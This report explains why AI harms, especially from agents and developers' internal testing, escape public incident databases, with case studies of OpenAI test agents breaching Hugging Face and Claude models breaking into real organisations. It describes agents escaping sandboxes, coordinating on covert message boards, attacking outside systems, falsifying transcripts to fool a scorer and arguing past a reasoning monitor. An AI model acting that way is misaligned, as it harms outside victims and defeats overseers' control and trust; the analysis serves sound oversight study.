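# Why harms from AI agents and internal lab use may never appear in incident records

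## How a harm enters an incident record, and where it drops out

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident. Since 2018 several organisations have kept public lists of such events. They took the idea from aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents and publish their findings so that the rest of the industry can avoid the same mistake. AI has no comparable investigators. The people who keep the AI lists depend on accounts that are already public, mainly stories in the news and trade press, as Richards, Benn and Zilka noted in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

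A list of this kind can include only what journalists were able to find out. That works fairly well for a robotaxi collision or a fake video of a politician. It works badly for AI agents, which are AI models that take actions by themselves through software tools, such as running code or filling in web forms. Agents do much of their work inside companies. Such a list also works badly for internal use, where AI developers run their own models in training, testing and daily work, whether or not they ever release them. When something goes wrong in either setting, employees may be the only witnesses.

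### The two main databases

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 as "a humble spreadsheet" (AIID, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026). Anyone can submit a source through a web form. Most people send news articles, but some send academic papers, court filings or social media posts. An editor then adds the source to an existing incident entry or writes a new entry, so one incident may have dozens of reports.

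*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Editors check whether each submission describes a specific event and identifies an AI system, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether harm or a credible near harm followed, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, they apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They do not rule on whether an allegation is true, and one good source can be enough evidence.

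The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses software for nearly all the sorting in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They work first from a summary and then from the articles themselves, and each event gets the most common label among its articles.

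For the OECD, an incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

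A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. Legislators have written narrower definitions of their own.

The AIID therefore counts near misses as incidents, while the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) counts them as hazards, a category that also includes forecasts and warnings. The hazards AIM listed on 1 December 2026 included a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that asset prices would collapse and a plan to put an AI data centre into orbit. AIID editors would normally reject both, because their guide excludes speculation without an event.

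*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, while AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Both have grown since. The AIID's numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026), and by 5 December the OECD's AIM listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined.

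AIM's total is larger partly because it counts some events more than once. Its software adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage of the same event is likely to open a new entry. This happens often because many news stories about AI failures appear weeks or years afterwards. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had a part in self-harm and found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained. The sorting can also combine separate events in one entry. An entry dated 1 December 2026 covered both a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network in Britain and a real breach of Canadian government systems. A separate entry from the same day covered what appears to be the same Canadian breach.

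### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

Before a harm can enter an incident record, somebody has to notice it. Suppose a supermarket's pricing software charges slightly more in one neighbourhood than in another. Each shopper sees one price and has nothing to compare it with. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes harms that exist only as an effect spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them, and gives recommendation systems as a likely source.

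Attribution means establishing that an AI system caused the event, and which system it was. A tenant rejected by a letting agency may blame a low salary or a weak reference and never learn that a scoring program ranked the applicants. AIID editors can accept an entry without knowing the exact model, but the source must show that AI had a part in the harm.

Next, somebody has to make a record, and the record has to survive. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives a traveller a wrong answer about refunds, and the traveller loses the fare. If the traveller took no screenshot and the airline deletes old chats, a journalist or a court has nothing to examine.

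A company that knows about a harm may still not disclose it. The airline, for example, may have kept the chat, and its support staff may have seen the same mistake fifty times. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says the main reason is that plaintiffs' lawyers can obtain written accounts of harm in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand other lawsuits were waiting on the result. Many companies collect complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". He advises them to gather incident data internally and have their lawyers turn it into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That would probably make products safer, but it would add nothing to the public databases.

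Companies seldom add much information even after an event becomes public. In 2023, AIID editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers (the organisations that put AI systems into use). Richards and colleagues found in 2025 that only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had such a response.

The fifth filter is capture, the step at which a database picks up a published report. A regional paper may run a story about a faked recording of a mayor in a language that no AIID contributor reads. By spring 2026, just 123 named people had sent 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, and most contributors send in articles they happen to come across. A deliberate search can find stories that contributors miss. In mid-2026 Atherton, an AIID editor, noticed reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents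 added between May and July came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Local journalists had already published the stories, some of them months earlier.

Last, the event has to fit the database's scope. If a student gets a wrong date from a chatbot, spots the error and moves on, AIID editors would treat it as a product fault and leave it out. Their guide also presumes against including some cases that are more relevant to this report: model errors that stay inside testing, security demonstrations with no real target, and aggregate claims that can't be broken down into identifiable events. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts as a near harm, but it usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. By the same reasoning, the AIID would usually exclude cases where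 a developer's own safeguard stops an agent in time. Editors can depart from these presumptions when a source documents a concrete event with real consequences.

### What the filters do together

Mengesha and colleagues give no numbers for the filters, so the pass rates below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each rate is the share of harms reaching a filter that get through it. Both example harms are hypothetical. The quiet one is a credit-scoring model marking down people from certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English. The conspicuous one is a chatbot's shocking reply to an American user, who posts it online.

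| Filter | Quiet harm | Conspicuous harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Attribution | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Recording | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Disclosure | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Scope | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Share that reaches the database | 0.008 (0.8%) | 0.367 (37%) |

The bottom row is the product of the six rates above it. If each harm happened 1,000 times, the database would hold 8 cases of the quiet harm and 367 of the conspicuous one. Someone counting entries would conclude that the conspicuous harm was about 46 times as common, even though both happened equally often.

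The gap is this large because the differences at each filter multiply. Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases in incident reporting "compound multiplicatively". The largest difference is at disclosure, where the conspicuous harm is three and a half times as likely to pass as the quiet one. At most of the other filters, it is no more than about twice as likely to pass. This multiplication also limits what any one remedy can do. If a law forced companies to disclose every quiet harm they had on record, the disclosure rate would rise from 0.2 to 1, and the share that reached the database would rise from 0.8% to 4%. The other 96% would still be missing, most of it because nobody had noticed the harm or connected it to an AI system.

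The biases that Mengesha and colleagues list also tend to affect the same events. A harm to poor people in a remote place is harder to detect, less likely to interest a newspaper and less likely to have a victim with a lawyer. An acute harm to one articulate English speaker is more likely to get through at nearly every stage.

### Why a rising count is hard to read

Both databases are recording more incidents. The AIID recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and AIM's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which drew on Stanford University's annual AI Index. These figures count recorded incidents, so they don't directly measure how dangerous AI has become.

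The number of entries depends on how much people use AI systems, how often a given amount of use causes harm, and what share of the harms gets through the filters. If people have ten million conversations with a system in a year and one in every 10,000 causes harm, there are 1,000 harms. At the quiet harm's rate of 0.8%, 8 of them become entries. If there are 16 entries the next year, the system may have become twice as harmful, people may have used it twice as much, or reporters may have taken an interest in the subject and raised the disclosure rate from 0.2 to 0.4. Use may also have quadrupled while the system became half as harmful. Telling these explanations apart requires figures on exposure (the number of people, conversations or decisions in which the harm could occur), which incident databases do not contain.

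Press attention certainly accounts for some of the growth. TIME attributed the AIID's increase in part to greater media coverage. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that AIM's incidents were rising in number but holding steady as a proportion of all AI-related news events. By December, the OECD described that proportion as falling on the monitor's front page. This is some evidence against the view that harm is increasing, but not very strong evidence. AI news also includes stories about product launches and stock prices, so a steady share is compatible with more harm, less harm or no change. Press attention also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted AIM's stories into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and found that some gained coverage while others lost it.

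Which incidents enter the AIID also depends on how much time its editors have. Many of the 109 incidents added between February and April 2026 came from Atherton's searches for missed cases, especially in the Balkan press. The next batch included a wrongful arrest that had happened in Maryland about five years earlier, in June 2021. Counts for past years therefore keep changing, and Atherton warns readers not to treat a cluster of new entries as a sign of how often a harm occurs.

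### The harms most likely to go missing

Four kinds of harm are especially likely to go unrecorded under these conditions: harms the victim cannot trace, diffuse or delayed harms, failures inside companies that use agents, and failures inside the developers' own labs.

Harms drop out at attribution when the victim cannot trace them to AI. The person knows about the lost job, the refused loan or the frozen account, and may complain loudly, but cannot see that software made or shaped the decision. If the complaint does not mention AI, journalists have no AI story to write and AIM's software has nothing to select, because AIM takes only events with an AI-related tag from Event Registry.

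Diffuse and delayed harms mostly go undetected, and those that are detected can still fall outside a database's scope. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues note that nobody can say exactly when the faulty parts of the system came into use or when the harm ended. It is also unclear whether such a case is one incident or one for every family. This scandal was severe enough to become famous, but a milder version spread over more people might show up only as a statistical disparity in an academic study. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID does index harms to society as a whole. Under the more restrictive 2026 guide, editors should file a disparity alone as an "issue", outside the incident count, until somebody identifies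 the events behind it.

When an agent fails inside a company that uses it, the usual obstacle is disclosure. Suppose an agent deletes a customer table and an engineer restores it from a backup that afternoon. The company has detected the failure, knows the cause and has probably written it up. It has no reason to tell anybody else, and the risk of lawsuits that McGregor raises is a reason not to. If nobody logged what the agent did, the event has already dropped out at the recording stage. A few cases do become public, such as Incident 1471 in the AIID, in which an internal agent at Meta gave advice that allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees who had no right to see it. Of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, Atherton placed 11 in a group that covers both agents and AI-assisted cyberattacks, and 27 in the group for scams and impersonation. Several agent cases from late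 July missed the cut-off for that batch. Even so, the difference may reflect who talks to reporters more than which failures are common, since fraud victims often do and systems administrators rarely do.

Failures inside developers' laboratories also stop at disclosure, where the developer controls nearly all the evidence. It holds the transcript (the stored record of what the model read, wrote and did), and there may be no customer or member of the public in a position to complain. A failure that the developer publishes may still be left out of the AIID, which by default excludes failures that stay inside testing. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that harms inside private organisations may be under-represented in the database, and caution that a lack of records is not evidence that a sector has had no incidents. A laboratory failure fits the AIID's definition much more easily once it affects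 somebody outside the developer, but that person then has to notice it and work out where it came from.

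## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to have no connection to the internet or the other agents. It had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

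Much of what outsiders know about the case comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote a technical report, with a shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI says its staff came across the agents' behaviour three times before the attack. The company learned that it was responsible only when it compared notes with Hugging Face.

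### Three sightings before the attack

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get. It left a note on an internal server shared by many agents, asking any agent with the file to upload it. The next day other agents found notes like this and began to write their own. The server became a message board, though OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet from runs where OpenAI had not allowed internet access. That day, agents in an unrelated research run wrote files to Hugging Face through other people's accounts. OpenAI lists this as the earliest confirmed case of its agents writing a file to an outside platform, and has found no link between it and the July attack.

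At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI mentions this in only one sentence of its history of the case, without naming the team or describing what it did next.

The second sighting came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using an improvised message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

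A week later the agents overloaded the server, and it failed. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, and responders found evidence of an administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw behind the break-in. The responders rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board as a side effect.

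OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff did not detect this second breakout.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed, cut off their access and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

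On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials on the internal server. The alert concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI's network, and nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced.

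Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, and had also found the name of OpenAI's internal server during its investigation. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. The company said so publicly on 21 July.

For a week after the attack ended, neither company had all the evidence. Hugging Face had detected the harm but had not publicly attributed it to anyone. OpenAI had transcripts that could have shown who was responsible, but it did not know there was an attack to look for. The companies compared evidence only because the agents had left stolen credentials where OpenAI could find them.

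The details took another month to come out. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding a fuller account and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI described the earlier activity at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

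Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared OpenAI's technical report with the one Hugging Face had published in late July. Hugging Face's report included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's was almost all text and left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

### Why the May sighting went no further

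The people in charge of the July response did not know what the internal team had seen in May. OpenAI says that the message board and the importance of the agents' communication were not apparent to them. This is hard to explain as a simple lack of information, because at least two groups of employees had already seen the board. The staff who handled the 27 June alert had identified it only eight days before the July incident.

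Part of OpenAI's explanation, given in its technical report, is that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual definitions of a safety or security incident, and that several specialist teams may need to work on the same case. An agent leaving a note for another agent can look like an oddity of training, but an intruder on a server is plainly a security problem. The July responders treated it as one by closing the hole, removing the credentials and rebuilding the machine.

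That would have been a reasonable response to a human intruder, but the agents had been looking for ways around their restrictions since May and were still taking the same test with the same incentives. Anyone who knew about the May sighting would have had more reason to expect them to try again.

The delay also affected the models. OpenAI reports that the agents that set up the new board in July had been trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. The company later examined a training run that contributed to the research model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common as the run went on. If someone with the power to stop training had learned of the May sighting, OpenAI might have caught the behaviour while it was still developing.

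OpenAI's planned reforms suggest that its staff lacked clear rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams had to respond, and who could stop a run or approve its restart. The company is now writing clearer ones. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, such a rule would have pointed towards a pause, since staff had already confirmed that the activity was real, but only if somebody had classed the alert as severe enough.

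OpenAI also had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. The agents' reasoning was often blunt. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then kept pursuing its goal. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate may overstate how well they work.

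Some warnings also appear to have reached senior people and had no effect. On 29 September the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of the article in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. According to the employees, executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the company added no security measures. As the newspaper described them, the emails concerned monitoring in general, so they do not explain what happened to the May sighting. However, they make it less likely that a better way to get warnings to executives would have been enough.

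Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. Nobody has yet publicly explained why the on-call staff thought it safe to let the evaluation continue on 27 June, or said whether anyone had told them what happened in May. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its processes shaped the response.

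### What would have become public without an outside victim

As well as attacking Hugging Face, agents worked their way into OpenAI's own network from 13 to 19 July. They gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers, and read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored by the company. This activity set off the 19 July alert. OpenAI says that none of it reached customer data or the company's products, and that it played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

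If the agents had attacked only OpenAI, the company would still have received the alert, and it would presumably have stopped the test and rebuilt the cluster. But no outside company would have had a break-in to report, and OpenAI could have decided whether to tell anyone else.

OpenAI's conduct before 21 July suggests that it would have kept quiet. It did not publish the May sighting, the June alert or the July server compromise when they happened. The only outside party it says it told was JFrog, which needed to know about the flaw in its software. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports a separate case in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it.

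I think OpenAI's openness after the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence of what it would have done without a victim. The company took responsibility publicly within about a day of linking its agents to the attack. It later described the break-in on its own network in some detail, although no outsider was likely to have discovered it. But by then it was already answering questions about Hugging Face, and leaving out the internal attack would have been risky. It is also easier to add details about an incident that is already public than to disclose a new one.

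A legal duty to report might have made the company's preferences matter less, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules may not cover a model kept for internal use. Even if the company had voluntarily announced the failure, the AI Incident Database might not have listed it, since the failure would have stayed inside testing.

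Whether an intrusion came to light also depended on the victim's size and alertness. Hugging Face had its own security staff and announced its break-in before OpenAI knew about it. The agents also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal, and they used an account at another service to store files. OpenAI identified both in its own investigation, and it still calls the second service only "Organization 1". A single account holder may not have known that anything was wrong.

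### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved, and the parties agreed terms on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood then spent two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data, bringing their total time on site to six days.

OpenAI defined the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the quality of OpenAI's response were out of scope.

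METR found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. News stories had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents already had a way to produce answers. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, but OpenAI had not switched on that check in its version of the test.

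The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems or run the research model, which OpenAI had restricted access to. They spoke to nine researchers and worked from data that the company supplied. The data at first included about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR raised concerns about gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first batch.

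To check the new set, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's activity that week, which is good evidence that OpenAI did not withhold a large group of the agents that used the board.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR could not rule out subtler changes. It also could not rule out tampering with the message board, because OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them.

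The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model missed data, made up differences between datasets and often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR did not catch it lying, but was not confident of being able to notice a lie. In *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported the investigators' own warning that this reliance on AI could weaken their findings. But they could not have covered the material in six days without AI.

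### The dispute over independence

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models for the analysis. OpenAI agreed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. METR states at the start of its report that, except where the text notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

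The noted redactions include some background on how OpenAI trained and used the research model. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response.

Critics were more concerned about what OpenAI had excluded from the investigation. On 1 September, Fortune (2026) described complaints about the six-day limit and the omission of the earlier escapes and the attack on OpenAI's network. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, objected to using trade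 secrets to justify restricted access. She told the New York Times that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though the companies behind them also care about intellectual property.

METR acknowledges much of this in its report, which lists the excluded topics and says that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators worried that a harsh experience might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and they admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly, extending the original two-day visit and supplying more data when asked.

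METR's position on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July seems sound. The investigators saw most of the relevant records, tested them for gaps and published findings embarrassing to OpenAI. The critics have a stronger case on who at OpenAI knew about the message board and why they let testing continue. METR had no mandate to investigate that. It did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check the company's claims. What the public knows about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI's own account and from what two employees told a newspaper.

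## Anthropic's search of its own past test runs

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its records for anything similar. Anthropic makes the Claude models and, like OpenAI, tests how well its models can attack computer systems. On the first day of the search, it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three break-ins at real organisations, the earliest of which happened in April.

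Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

### Break-ins that drew no complaint

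All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside firm that builds security tests, supplied them. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection.

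In the four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude then entered that company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

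Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. In one of the incidents, PyPI's automated security checks had removed the malicious package. But the checks had handled it as malware, and the PyPI team learned about the test behind it from Anthropic.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had no help from a victim that had noticed the break-in. The only good evidence was in its own transcripts. The oldest of the transcripts it found in July had been in its files for about three months.

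### The odds of finding six runs in 141,006

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that before July Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them live. For most, it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for learning about common behaviour but can easily miss rare behaviour.

Six runs in 141,006 is one in every 23,501. If a reviewer had picked 1,000 of the runs at random, each of the six would have had a 0.71% chance of being in the sample and a 99.29% chance of being left out. The chance of missing all six would have been 0.9929^6, or about 95.8%, so the reviewer would have had about a 4.2% chance of picking at least one.

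To find the sample size that gives a 95% chance, set the probability that all six escape to 5%:

(1 − n / 141,006)⁶ = 0.05

This gives n ≈ 55,400, or 39% of all runs. Finding one bad run is also easier than finding every incident. Two of the three incidents each happened in a single run, so a reviewer who missed that run would have missed the incident.

| Runs read at random | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including all three incidents |
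|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2% | under 0.001% |
| 14,100 (a tenth) | 47% | 0.3% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 137,400 | almost 100% | 95% |

These figures are based on the assumption that a reviewer who reads a bad run will recognise it. That is optimistic, because each of the break-ins took the model about 10 to 34 hours of active work and left a very long transcript.

A clean sample is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If a reviewer reads 1,000 of these runs and finds no break-ins, there could still be as many as 420 runs with break-ins among the 141,006, at the 95% confidence level.

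Sampling works much better when the behaviour is common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on its own capture-the-flag challenge. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A random sample of ten runs would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of those nine.

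### What a targeted search can miss

A targeted search keeps only the runs that show a sign the harmful ones are expected to share. Anthropic's largest search, which it described on 9 September, covered roughly 481 million transcripts from security tests, other evaluations and training. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then read those.

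If every break-in leaves such a sign, the initial scan discards 98% of the transcripts without losing any cases, and break-ins are about 52 times as common in the flagged transcripts as in the full collection. Even a random sample of 55,400 of the 481 million transcripts would have had less than a 0.1% chance of including any of the seven bad runs that Anthropic knew about by then.

Anthropic's July search missed a fourth break-in. To save time, the company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a batch from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, the nonprofit that had investigated OpenAI's agents. The batch included the break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026, about seven months earlier. The 141,006 runs searched in July did not include that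 batch, so even a perfect review of them would not have found the break-in.

A search can also miss cases because of the signs it looks for. Scanning transcripts for web addresses works well when a test is supposed to be offline, since any address is suspicious. The scan is much less informative when the model is meant to browse real websites, because nearly every transcript will contain an address and the harmful step may be an ordinary click.

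The software that reads the flagged transcripts can also be wrong. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the earlier break-ins, the ones that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But the monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the incidents. The model had argued at length that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted the argument.

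A company could check its filter by reading a random sample of the transcripts it discarded, which would reveal a badly broken filter but not one that missed a few serious cases. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 472 million discarded transcripts and found nothing, they still could not rule out a miss rate of 0.3%, or about 1.4 million transcripts.

The larger search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. In a separate check of recent internal tests, Anthropic found more configuration mistakes that its models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. These near misses had no victim who could have reported them.

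### Anthropic's changing account of the cause

In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and setup around a model. An alignment failure, or misalignment, means that the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. Anthropic argued that Claude could reasonably have taken real systems for simulated ones, because Anthropic had told it to attack a target and said that the internet was unavailable, but had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic also pointed out that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that the target was real.

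Some evidence in the same report already suggested otherwise. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that the internet was not real.

By 9 September, Anthropic had changed its mind and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also restarted the research model that had stopped by itself. It kept attacking on most attempts, so its good behaviour in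 the original run may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better, attacking much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. The company still believes, surely rightly, that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But the AISI case is evidence that configuration mistakes are not the whole explanation. AISI had connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose, and the model still went beyond the limits of the test in about a fifth of the runs.

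An incident record can keep the first explanation of an event after it has been corrected. The OECD monitor's entry of 1 September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), describes break-ins at three organisations between April and July and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and gave an earlier starting date and a different view of the cause. A researcher counting causes from the original entry would attribute the case to misconfiguration.

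### A homicide tip and 20 visa applications

Anthropic disclosed a further group of less serious cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and bypassed restrictions on data access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

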